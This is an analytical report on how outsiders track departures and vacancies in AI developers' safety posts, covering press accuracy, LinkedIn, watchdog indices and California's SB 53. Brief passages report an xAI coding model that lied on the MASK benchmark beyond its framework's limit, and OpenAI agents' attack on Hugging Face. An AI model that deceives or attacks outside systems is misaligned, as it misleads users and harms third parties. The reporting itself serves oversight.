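The record still has gaps. The Trust began with five members, and had four after Bernanke joined and three after Cuéllar left. If it still has five seats, one was already empty in July, and the Bernanke post doesn't mention the vacancy. Two founding trustees, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, are also missing from the July list. The January and July posts don't explain when or why they left, though Anthropic may well have done so elsewhere. By then, four of the five names on the founding list were out of date.

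Cuéllar's move also raises a question about conflicts of interest. Trustees hold no shares in Anthropic so that they can judge the company independently, but Cuéllar, a trustee, took a job with it. Anthropic disclosed this plainly, but didn't say when the two sides began discussing the job or whether Cuéllar stepped back from the Trust's work during those discussions. There is no sign of anything improper, but an outsider would want those details.

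An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that Cuéllar would report to Daniela Amodei, the company's president (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). Anthropic's own post quotes Amodei but doesn't describe the reporting line. The reporting line would matter more for an RSO, because someone who reports to the head of a product team may find it harder to block that team's release.

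Anthropic publicises trustees much more readily than the leaders of its safety teams. One likely reason is that the Trust works partly through reputation. It is meant to reassure the public, which it can hardly do if nobody knows who is on it, and a Nobel laureate is worth announcing. Most of the trustees also came from outside the company, which fits the pattern at OpenAI.

A less flattering possibility is that Anthropic discloses departures only when it also has an appointment to announce. In these cases, it disclosed McCandlish's exit as RSO with Kaplan's appointment, Bahl's and Robinson's exits with Cuéllar's appointment, and Cuéllar's own exit with his new job. No appointment accompanied Sharma's resignation, which he disclosed himself in a letter. Three announcements and one letter are too few to establish a pattern. A better test would be an RSO who resigned before Anthropic had found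 a successor, but no such case is known.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The evidence on the other three developers is much thinner, and it would be a mistake to read that as evidence of secrecy.

Google DeepMind has named the people who lead its main safety councils. In an April 2025 post, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, it wrote that Shane Legg, a co-founder, led its AGI Safety Council, which looks at extreme risks from very capable systems. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior director for responsibility, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. The post didn't list the other members.

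That gives outsiders a baseline for the councils' leaders but not for the other members. Legg and Ibrahim also hold prominent jobs, which makes their departures easier to notice. If the chief operating officer left the company, the business press would cover it, and an attentive reader could work out that a council needed a new co-chair. An ordinary member could step down without any similar coverage. It is unclear whether all three still lead the councils, and whether Google DeepMind would announce a change or simply print a different name in its next post.

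Meta's best-known case dates from November 2023, when The Information reported that the company had broken up its Responsible AI team, which worked on making its AI products safer and fairer. Most of the members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. News of a team's closure at OpenAI also came from the press, and OpenAI likewise said the work would continue elsewhere.

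The case is weak evidence of how Meta would handle a change today. The team's leader had no duties under a framework for severe AI risks in 2023, because Meta did not publish its first one until February 2025. It is unclear whether Meta has since replaced anyone responsible for that framework.

At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the best-documented recent exits are of founders. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced their departures on X in the same week as Sharma, and by Tech Brew's count half of the founding members had then left. Tech Brew doesn't describe either man as safety staff. Their messages sounded friendly, but Musk implied that he had pushed them out. When the people involved publicly disagree about whether someone resigned, an outsider can record the exit but has little hope of recording the reason correctly.

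CNN reported in January 2026 that three people who worked on safety at xAI, including its head of product safety, had announced on X that they were leaving. Their posts made the departures public almost at once. It is unclear whether xAI named a new head of product safety, gave the work to an existing manager or left the post empty.

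## How reliable are press reports and professional profiles as a record?

When a developer doesn't announce a change, outsiders have to piece it together from news articles, LinkedIn profiles and whatever the people involved choose to write. These sources are quite good at revealing that somebody has left, but much worse at establishing which post the person held. A tracker (an outside project that repeatedly records what developers do) needs to know both.

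### David Robinson's title

On Friday 2 October 2026, Business Insider reported, citing an OpenAI spokesperson, that David Robinson had left the company the week before. The Indian news site Mint picked up the story and described him as OpenAI's "Safety Systems team leader". In China, 钛媒体's *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人离职* gave him the same title, while in Russia, Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* called him head of the safety department.

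Robinson described his job differently in his essay for The Atlantic: "I led the writing of the safety reports we published with each major launch." Mint later quoted the passage. Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* adds that he led transparency work within the safety team, oversaw the reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework.

That is a lot of responsibility, but it isn't the job of running Safety Systems. Johannes Heidecke had that job until July 2026, and in August OpenAI's spokesperson called his successor, Saachi Jain, head of safety. Robinson could have held the post in late September only if Jain had given it up within about six weeks and no one had reported it.

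A tracker that updated its list of posts from the first reports would have had this entry for head of Safety Systems on 3 October: "Robinson, left September 2026, no successor named". The vacancy would have been false, because Jain was almost certainly still in the post. The list would also have shown Robinson and Heidecke running the same team at the same time, since Mint wrote that OpenAI had promoted Robinson to lead Safety Systems in 2024. Anyone counting departures would have concluded that OpenAI had lost two heads of Safety Systems in three months. The entry would also have missed the change that mattered, which was the departure of the main drafter of OpenAI's safety framework.

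The tracker could have caught the mistake before the essay came out. Mint's first article ends with a list of people who left OpenAI in 2026, including Heidecke as "Head of Safety Systems". Comparing each newly reported holder of a role with the last recorded one takes a minute and would have exposed the conflict.

The error probably began with a small change of wording, from a leader *on* the team to the leader *of* it. Mint's later article calls Robinson "a prominent leader on OpenAI's Safety Systems team", which is compatible with his own account. *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, calls him "Safety Head" in the headline but head of the "safety systems transparency team" in the text. Kommersant got his title wrong even though it cited Robinson's own essay.

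### Who was leaving on 24 July?

The date of Heidecke's departure is similarly easy to confuse. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported on 9 July 2026 that one of OpenAI's top safety and policy executives would leave on 24 July. Readers without a subscription see only the headline and first two sentences, which don't name the executive. The next day, Wired reported that Heidecke was leaving. Anyone who found Chang's headline afterwards could easily take "safety chief" to mean Heidecke and record 24 July as his last day.

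The executive was almost certainly Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist. 莊, in *OpenAI再失一名元老！首席未來學家月底離職、服務逾9年、敢跟馬斯克拍桌*, reported that Achiam had announced on social media on Wednesday 8 July that he would leave on the 24th. Chang's article appeared within a day of that post and before Wired's report about Heidecke, at 08:31 on 9 July in Taipei, when it was still 8 July in California. Achiam also fits the description, since he had worked on AI regulation with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, and had previously led the Mission Alignment team.

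So 24 July is not evidence of when Heidecke left.

The two accounts of Achiam's exit also differ on who disclosed it. Chang attributes the news to OpenAI, while 莊 attributes it to Achiam's own post. Both may be accurate if OpenAI confirmed the departure when a reporter asked. But a tracker that relied on Chang alone might credit OpenAI with announcing a departure that Achiam had disclosed himself.

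In both cases a headline gave someone a more senior safety job than they held. This is understandable, because "safety chief" is short and most readers have never heard of a chief futurist, but a tracker shouldn't take a title from a headline.

### Memos, spokespeople and unnamed staff

Leaked memos are usually the best evidence of an internal change. Managers write them for staff, who would notice a wrong name. The memos often identify the successor and the new reporting line, as the one about Heidecke's exit did. They are less reliable on timing, because managers often describe changes before they happen.

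Most people also learn of a memo from articles that summarize other articles, and details get lost. Engadget and PYMNTS summarized Wired's report on the Heidecke memo differently. Engadget wrote in its standfirst that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the role, which sounds as if the role was abolished. PYMNTS wrote that Jain became interim head under that executive, so the post survived with a new holder and a new boss. A tracker that used Engadget's summary would have deleted a post that still existed.

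A company spokesperson speaks on the record and has access to the facts, so an outright false statement would be risky. But a spokesperson can choose which questions to answer. When a reporter writes that a spokesperson confirmed the exit of "the head of Safety Systems", the spokesperson may have confirmed only the exit, and the reporter may have added the title. The brief item in 钛媒体 doesn't make clear whether the spokesperson used the title.

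Spokespeople also choose how to describe a change. When OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team, it called the team a support function. Panda (2026) wrote in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* that the team had existed to keep the company's models safe and aligned with human values. OpenAI abolished a safety post by Panda's description, but probably not by its own.

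Panda also called the closure the second time that OpenAI had disbanded a core safety unit, after Superalignment. That count leaves out the AGI Readiness team, perhaps because Panda didn't consider it a core unit. Whatever the reason, anyone tracking these changes should count the closures themselves.

Unnamed staff can reveal what a company won't confirm, but readers can't judge these sources' knowledge or motives. It helps to separate what the sources saw from what they thought of it. For instance, an unnamed person who had seen OpenAI's 2024 announcement about Aleksander Mądry was a better source for its wording than for how prominent his new job was.

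Several articles can also rest on a single source. Mint based its first article on Business Insider's report, and 钛媒体 probably relied on the same report, since it cites a spokesperson and gives the same details about Robinson's work. Outlets in two countries therefore gave him the same title, but their agreement adds almost no evidence that the title is correct.

### LinkedIn profiles

Profiles cover people whom journalists ignore, and they usually give a start date as well as an end date. News can also appear there first, as it did in 2025 with Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's LinkedIn post about his internship. But LinkedIn members write their own entries without needing an employer to approve the title, and the leader of a group of four may use the same word as the leader of a department.

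Readers can also interpret the same profile differently. Mint drew on Robinson's LinkedIn page to report that OpenAI had promoted him to lead Safety Systems in 2024. Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026), whose account matches Robinson's essay, also used his profile but reported that he worked on that team from October 2024 to October 2026, doing transparency work within a group called Trustworthy AI.

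LinkedIn gives dates only to the month. Robinson's entry ends in October 2026, but Business Insider reported on 2 October that he had left the week before, which would have been in September. In his essay, published by 3 October, he wrote that he had resigned "this week". Perhaps he gave notice in September and his employment ended in October. The few days' difference hardly matters in his case, but it would to anyone measuring disclosure lags, because an end date of "October 2026" could mean any of 31 days and most of the known lags at OpenAI were a week or two.

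People also may update their profiles the day they change jobs, six months later or never. An out-of-date profile looks the same as a current one. LinkedIn doesn't publish an edit history, so a visitor can't see when somebody added an entry or what job title it showed last month.

A tracker can partly fix this by saving dated copies of profiles. If the copy from 1 March lists somebody as head of a team and the copy from 1 April doesn't, the person edited the profile in March, though the job itself may have changed earlier. LinkedIn restricts automated copying, so a small project would probably have to save the copies by hand, which is manageable for 20 people but tedious for 500.

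We can't tell from this how often profiles are wrong or updated late. Finding out would require comparing a large sample of profiles with employers' records, to check the titles and count the days between each change and the update. A figure for all LinkedIn users might not apply to senior safety staff, who have more reason than most to be discreet and whose profiles journalists read.

### Letters, job advertisements and system cards

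A resignation letter is first-hand evidence that somebody has left, and sometimes of the exact day. Mrinank Sharma announced his resignation from Anthropic on his last day there, though Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he didn't give a specific reason. Robinson explained his reasons at length, but a person who has just quit is not a neutral judge of the employer. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), some readers responded that people who leave AI companies on grounds of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. That is a fair request, though it bears on Robinson's motives and not on whether he left.

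Someone writing such a letter may not know who will take over, and has little reason to mention it. When Achiam announced that he was leaving, OpenAI had not said whether anyone would replace him. A tracker should record that as "successor unknown", because the company might already have chosen someone or might not want a chief futurist at all.

Job advertisements are written by the employer and often describe a post's duties in more detail than the company's safety framework does. They are weaker evidence of a vacancy, because a company may advertise before the current holder leaves, or advertise a post that nobody has held. OpenAI's advertisement for a Head of Preparedness in December 2025 confirmed a vacancy only because Candela had already left and Sam Altman promoted the opening himself. When an advertisement disappears, the company may have hired someone or stopped looking.

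System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, can help if they credit staff by name. A credit shows that someone worked on that model, but the work may have ended months before publication, and the list of contributors may not give job titles. If a name that appeared in several cards is missing from the next one, the person may have resigned, moved to another project or just not worked on that model, so the absence justifies little more than asking the company about it.

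### What staff may tell reporters

Many of these sources depend on current or former employees being willing to talk, and OpenAI used to discourage this financially. From at least 2019, departing staff had to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company or disclose confidential matters to keep their vested shares, which often made up most of their pay. The practice became public in May 2024 because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit the month before, refused to sign and gave the details to Vox.

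OpenAI then changed its exit agreements. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and OpenAI told former staff that it would not hold them to the non-disparagement terms unless those terms were mutual.

The change matters for the record because former staff know about unannounced departures. That August, Fortune (2024) interviewed Kokotajlo for an article on the exodus of safety researchers. The article named eight people who had left besides the two leaders of Superalignment. Under the old agreement, giving such an interview would have put his shares at risk.

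Robinson's essay suggests that people leaving OpenAI can now criticise it openly. But leaked memos tend to come from people who still work there, and they remain bound by confidentiality rules. (California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but that is different from a general right to leak.)

On 2 October 2026, the same day as the first report about Robinson, The Wall Street Journal reported that three OpenAI safety researchers had left. A spokesperson said OpenAI had dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to 凤凰网's account of the statement, an internal investigation had confirmed that they handled such information outside company procedures, which destroyed the trust their work required. Kommersant adds that OpenAI accused them of passing confidential information to an AI safety organisation.

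OpenAI's position is partly reasonable. A company that builds powerful models has to keep some technical details secret, and it can't let each employee decide which outsiders may see them. Achiam agreed that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but he wrote that OpenAI had said too little about what kind of information was involved to justify such a drastic step.

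Achiam's objection matters here too. The name of a new team leader is not a technical secret, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that the three researchers lost their jobs for sharing news about staff. But if OpenAI doesn't explain what they shared, a cautious employee may decide forwarding a memo about a reorganisation isn't worth the risk. Reporters would then depend more on people who have already left, and the public would hear about internal moves later. It is too soon to tell whether this is happening.

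### How much corroboration is enough?

The standard of proof for a claim should depend on how serious an error would be. Anthropic, for example, promises to maintain its Responsible Scaling Officer post, so a tracker that wrongly reports the post vacant may be accusing the company of breaking its own policy. Getting a departure date wrong by three days is much less serious.

| Claim | Enough to record it as fact | What to record otherwise |
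|---|---|---|
| A person has left | One first-hand statement from the person or the company, or a memo that a named outlet has seen | "Reported", with the source |
| The person held a particular post | A company document or direct quotation that gives the title, with no conflict with the last known holder | The person's own description of the work |
| The change took effect on a particular day | A statement or document that gives the day | The earliest and latest possible dates |
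| A successor has taken over | A company statement or a memo; a profile alone is provisional | "Successor unknown" |
| The post is vacant | Proof that the last holder has left *that post*, and a company statement, memo or advertisement showing that nobody has replaced them | "Holder unknown" |
| The company has abolished the post | Confirmation from the company, or a framework that no longer includes it | "Disputed" or "reported", with both accounts |
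| Why the person left | Nothing; attribute the reason to whoever gave it | The same |

Two articles count as two sources only if neither relies on the other or on the same original report.

Under this rule, a tracker could have recorded Robinson's departure on 3 October, because a spokesperson had confirmed it. It would have marked his title as uncertain until his essay appeared, and it would have kept Jain listed as head of Safety Systems.

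## Which outside groups track AI developers, and do they record who holds safety posts?

Several outside projects monitor AI developers, but none of the main ones appears to keep a current list of who holds safety posts. Most track policy texts, scores or incidents. They mention staff only when a resignation or reorganisation makes the news.

The reported break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 is a reasonable test of outside trackers. The team was well known, its leader changed jobs, and the press covered the story widely, so a tracker that missed it would probably miss less publicized changes too. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, so a good entry would give both accounts and add that Dylan Scandinaro no longer leads it.

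### Promises compared with conduct

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compares AI companies' safety promises with what the companies do, and logs policy changes and breaches on a dashboard called Watchtower. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, gives the example of xAI, whose August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The group also questions companies directly. For example, it asked Google whether the company had published new risk evaluations for an upgraded Gemini mode.

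The xAI breach was easy to establish because the limit and the score were both public. Staffing changes seldom leave that kind of evidence. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigns no role to a Head of Preparedness, so moving Scandinaro to other work did not change any policy and probably did not violate one. The Midas Project could still have covered the move, but it is unclear whether it did. A vacancy in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) post would fit Watchtower better because Anthropic has promised to maintain the post, but someone would first have to discover the vacancy.

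The Midas Project's Seoul Tracker has a narrower purpose, which is to follow a promise that sixteen companies made to governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul to adopt policies for evaluating severe risks. The group reported that many had fallen short (The Midas Project, 2025). A company can keep that promise regardless of who runs its safety team. The OpenAI Files, an archive that the group helped to publish in 2025, is more relevant to personnel because it collects concerns about OpenAI's governance and leadership. But it covers only one company and is not a dated list of posts. It is unclear whether it has an entry for the July 2026 change.

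The research organisation METR keeps a simpler record, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists companies' published frameworks and has fields for the dates each was published and last updated. Readers can use it to find when Anthropic last revised its policy, but not who administers it.

### How automated comparison works

A page-comparison tool downloads a web page on a schedule, strips out menus and other clutter, and compares the remaining text with the last saved copy. If the text has changed, the tool saves the new version, marks the added or deleted words, and may send an alert. Some services then grade the change by importance.

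Open Terms Archive checks 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day in its EU collection, so it should detect a change within about 12 hours. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* covers 59 AI platforms and includes safety frameworks. It recently issued a "medium" alert when the coding tool Cursor changed the date on its privacy policy from 29 September to 11 October 2026.

A new date on a privacy policy therefore triggers an alert, but a new RSO at Anthropic doesn't, because Anthropic's policy doesn't name the officer. The method would work better on pages that contain names, such as a company's leadership page, where a tool would detect a replacement as soon as the company edited the page. A tool that watched OpenAI's careers site would have flagged the December 2025 advertisement for a Head of Preparedness the day it appeared, but that was long after the last holder had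 left.

### Do the scored indices measure changes of staff?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, publishes the most detailed scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), twice a year. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Institute staff collect public documents and press reports and survey the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then assign the grades.

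The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, about eight weeks before the reported end of the Preparedness team, so this edition could not have included it. A fairer test is whether the edition included changes from earlier in the year.

The indicator most closely related to personnel is "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record". It covers whether staff can raise safety concerns without fear, and one of its six kinds of evidence is "departures linked to safety governance". In early 2026, OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic, and three people who worked on safety left xAI. The indicator's entries include none of these events. The only new case listed for OpenAI is the firing of an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature, though the company gave a different reason for the firing.

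The institute could justify leaving the others out. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that all seven members had moved to other teams, so strictly speaking nobody left. Sharma gave no specific reason for leaving, which makes it hard to link his exit to safety governance. But if the institute omitted them for these reasons, the indicator tracks disputes over safety rather than changes in who is responsible for it, and would never include a quiet replacement.

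Even a departure that did qualify would hardly affect a company's score. The institute lets reviewers decide how to weight the indicators and evidence within a domain. If a reviewer weighted everything equally, departures would make up 1/144 of the overall score, or about 0.7%, because they are one of six kinds of evidence for the indicator, which is one of four in its domain, and the domain is one of six.

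The Future of Life Institute publishes a grade for each domain but not for each indicator, so readers can't learn from OpenAI's grade whether the company has a Head of Preparedness. In Governance and Accountability, the domain that contains this indicator, the institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. They gave failing grades to Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

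Another indicator, "Risk Governance", covers whether companies "establish clear risk ownership", meaning that somebody is responsible for each risk, and whether they have independent oversight. It belongs to the Safety Frameworks domain, where Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute recommends, for example, that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer, and says it is unclear which body there could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

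The index occasionally reveals that a safety post exists. Meta told the institute that it was drafting a procedure for sending staff reports about severe risks to its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. Outsiders can now look for whoever holds the second title, which is more than most frameworks let them do. The institute also asks companies in its survey whether their emergency plans include "a named incident commander", but it doesn't ask for the name.

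Facts about people also become outdated between editions. The institute's entry on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, carried over from 2025, describes a five-member body. When Ben Bernanke joined that July, Anthropic's announcement implied that there were four members.

### Ratings of the written frameworks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates AI developers' safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied SaferAI's 65 weighted criteria to 12 frameworks, under four headings that include risk governance. Anthropic scored highest, with about a third of the available marks, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the principle and 100% for exemplary implementation (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025). According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026.

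SaferAI scores a company's written framework, so a company can earn credit for creating a post and keep that credit while the post is vacant. When Scandinaro changed jobs, SaferAI had no reason to change OpenAI's score, because the framework's text stayed the same. This is a sensible way to judge a framework, but it does not show who is carrying it out.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much developers disclose about their models. The Future of Life Institute cites the index's October 2023 and May 2024 editions as an early baseline for the field. It is unclear whether any of the index's indicators covers who is responsible for safety, or whether a developer would lose points for leaving such a post vacant.

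AI Lab Watch scored companies on actions they could take to improve safety, such as preparing to protect their models from theft. In the launch post, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, founder Zach Stein-Perlman described collecting such actions; he did not set out to list individuals' roles. He announced on the site that he was no longer maintaining it as of September 2025, though he might return or hand it to someone else. Nobody is known to have taken over the scorecard, but the Future of Life Institute has extended his list of companies' safety research to May 2026.

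### The OECD's entry of 16 August

The incidents monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, is the only tracker here known to have recorded the July change. Its entry is dated 16 August 2026, about two weeks after the reported event, and contains no information beyond the press coverage it relies on.

The OECD labels both the summary and the explanation of how the monitor classified the event as AI-generated, and warns readers not to report them as the official view of the organisation or its members. The entry classifies the disbanding as a "hazard" on the grounds that losing a team dedicated to catastrophic risk could plausibly lead to harm, although nobody had reported any.

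That reasoning would exclude most staff changes. If one competent person had replaced another as Head of Preparedness, the monitor would have had no plausible harm to cite and probably would not have created an entry. The form also suits failures of AI systems better than changes at companies. It has fields for the industry, the type of harm and the task the AI system was performing, but none for the post, the person who left, the successor or the date of the change.

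The database entry is dated 16 August and doesn't mention OpenAI's denial, which came two days later. The Next Web updated its own article on the day of the denial and admitted that it should have sought comment before publishing.

### A register of people

One project, Rice's *AI Watch*, does list people and organisations connected with AI safety, along with 9,061 positions and their start and end dates where he knows them. This is the right kind of record for tracking who holds safety posts, but Rice last updated it on 16 June 2024.

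It also has large gaps. About 12% of the positions have no start date and 68% have no end date. A reader can't tell whether a missing end date means the person still held the position or nobody had filled in the date.

The entries for some well-known safety leaders are misleading. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team until May 2024, is listed under four organisations, but not OpenAI. Johannes Heidecke, who took over OpenAI's Safety Systems that year, is listed under two other organisations, though OpenAI's list includes a "Johannes H." who may be the same man.

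Rice writes on AI Watch's *About* page that start and end dates are hard to find and that he looked for people informally. He built the site to cover a whole field, with a few contributors and a small amount of private funding. A register of people with duties under a safety framework would be far smaller, perhaps a few dozen posts at the largest developers, and one person might be able to keep it current.

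His policy on removals would also suit such a register. He will generally delete information if the person has a good reason for wanting it private and it isn't easy to find elsewhere. Under that policy, a junior researcher who had changed careers might be able to have their entry removed, but a Head of Preparedness whose appointment the chief executive had announced on X would not.

None of these projects, or of those the Future of Life Institute lists as related work, appears to keep a current public register of who holds safety roles. The search was not exhaustive, and a small or private register may exist.

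| Project | What it records | Latest known activity | Field for the holder of a post | OpenAI's July 2026 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchtower | Changes to safety policies, and breaches | 2026 | None known | Unclear |
| Seoul Tracker | Whether companies kept their 2024 promises | Report of February 2025 | None known | Unclear |
| The OpenAI Files | Concerns about OpenAI's governance and leadership | 2025 | None known | Unclear |
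| AI Lab Watch | Companies' safety actions | Stopped in September 2025 | None known | No, had already stopped |
| AI Safety Index | Evidence and grades on 37 indicators | July 2026 | No, though some entries name people | No, evidence ended on 3 June |
| SaferAI's ratings | Quality of written frameworks | July 2026 | None known | Unclear, but no reason for a score to change |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure about models | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
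| OECD's incidents monitor | Incidents and hazards in the press | August 2026 or later | No | Yes, on 16 August, from press coverage |
| AI Watch | People and their positions | June 2024 | Yes | No, out of date |
| ConductAtlas | Edits to web pages | 2026 | No | No, found only an unrelated edit |

### Counts of people who have left

Former staff and journalists sometimes supply the missing counts. The best known comes from former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and about 16 remained. By that count, about 14 had left, or 47%, which the headline gave as "nearly half".

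OpenAI neither confirmed nor disputed the figures. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its record on safety and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. Goldman added this response the day after publication.

Kokotajlo knew the staff and said openly that his numbers were approximate. The weak point is the figure of 30, because he didn't list who belonged to the group. If all ten leavers Goldman names were among the 30, about four more departures are unnamed, and an outsider can't check them. Including or excluding a few borderline members would also change the percentage noticeably. If the group had numbered 35 and the same 14 had left, the share would be 40%.

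A count of this kind shows little about who is in charge. Half the researchers could leave while every safety role-holder stayed, or the only person with authority to delay a release could resign and barely affect the total. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. His estimate is better evidence of how many experienced people OpenAI had lost than of whether anyone was still doing their work.

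Counts of executives and teams need the same care. The Next Web cites a Business Insider tally of 12 executives who had left OpenAI in 2026 by mid-August. The departures it describes include the chief revenue officer and the head of applications, so the tally isn't a measure of safety staff. The Next Web also calls Preparedness the third safety structure that OpenAI had taken apart, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. That count omits Mission Alignment, which would make Preparedness the fourth. If OpenAI's denial is right, Preparedness doesn't belong on the list.

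### Could embedded assessors report on safety posts?

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four AI safety and research organisations would work with it as "embedded assessors". Sam Altman had earlier promised outside researchers employee-like access. People with such access would soon learn who ran each safety team, whether or not the company had announced it.

The pilot gives assessors less access. Head Topics' copy of an NPR story, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She said the assessors had very narrow scopes, only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research, one of the assessors, said it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee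 the company hasn't approved in advance.

It is unclear whether the assessors may report on who holds governance posts. OpenAI describes their work as technical, saying that some will study how to prevent models from behaving badly and others how to detect it. An assessor might need to know who approved a safeguard to judge it, but might not be allowed to publish the name. Assessors can publish their findings only after OpenAI has redacted confidential information, and the company could treat an unannounced vacancy as confidential.

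OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and they can use an existing process to get a statement from OpenAI about something they have learned informally. If an assessor noticed that nobody had led a safety team for two months, they might get an answer on the record through that process, provided the company cooperated.

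Outside assessors will at least notice when their own contacts change. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has since fired him, so the evaluators would have needed a new contact at once. OpenAI could let future assessors name, in each published report, the employee who was responsible for the safeguards they examined, so that readers could compare the names across reports.

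## Would California's SB 53 or other US state laws require notice of a change?

SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, does not require a developer to name the people in its safety roles or to disclose when one of them leaves. Some of its clauses could indirectly require disclosure, mainly if a company abolishes a post that has real duties under its published framework. An ordinary replacement would almost certainly not trigger a disclosure requirement.

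The governor approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and the act took effect in January 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has an unofficial copy of the full text, *California SB 53* (2025). Several law firms have published summaries, some of which describe stricter rules than the act contains.

### Who has to publish a framework?

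The act applies to any "frontier developer", meaning someone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties that could matter here fall only on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document to comply with the act.

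The revenue test leaves out a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells very little. Such a company could train a model as powerful as OpenAI's and still have no duty to publish a framework. It would only have to publish a short transparency report with each new model, giving details such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Anyone could use that contact to ask who runs the safety team, but the act doesn't require the company to answer.

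In its transparency reports, a large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the other steps it took under its framework, but it doesn't have to name whoever approved the release.

### Offices, people and companies

A large developer must write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, the ninth of which is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". These processes include testing models for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards and responding to serious incidents.

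That is the only item on the list that deals with governance in general, and it doesn't mention posts or people. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), a law firm, reads more into the list, describing a framework that "assigns governance and decision-making responsibilities". A good framework would do that, but even on the firm's reading, a developer could assign the responsibilities to an office or a committee without naming anyone.

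OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework assigns responsibilities to corporate entities. It adds only that internal governance includes managing risks throughout a model's life and continuing legal and compliance reviews. This description is so general that it would remain true even if every safety leader at the company resigned, so it hardly ever goes out of date.

Anthropic promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy to maintain the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), but it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. The act requires a developer to comply with its own "frontier AI framework", so California can probably enforce the promise only if the Frontier Compliance Framework repeats it or incorporates it by reference. It is unclear whether that document does either, or whether it names the officer.

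Developers could use their own frameworks to commit themselves to giving notice. Each framework must describe how the developer revisits and updates it, "including any criteria that trigger updates". Anthropic, for instance, could list a change of Responsible Scaling Officer as one of those criteria and promise to publish the new officer's name within ten days. That promise would be legally binding, because the act requires a developer to comply with its own framework. This is probably the simplest way to get notice of staff changes under existing law, though a cautious company lawyer would advise against the promise because it would be binding.

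### What counts as a material modification

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It can carry out the review, decide that nothing needs to change and publish nothing, and it doesn't have to release the results of the review either. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) writes that a framework must be updated at least annually, and Mayer Brown (2025) and ZwillGen (2025) also describe a yearly update, but the law requires only the review to be yearly.

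A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the modified version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

SB 53's 30-day period starts when a developer changes its framework. If the framework names only a role, and not the person who holds it, replacing that person or leaving the role vacant does not start the period.

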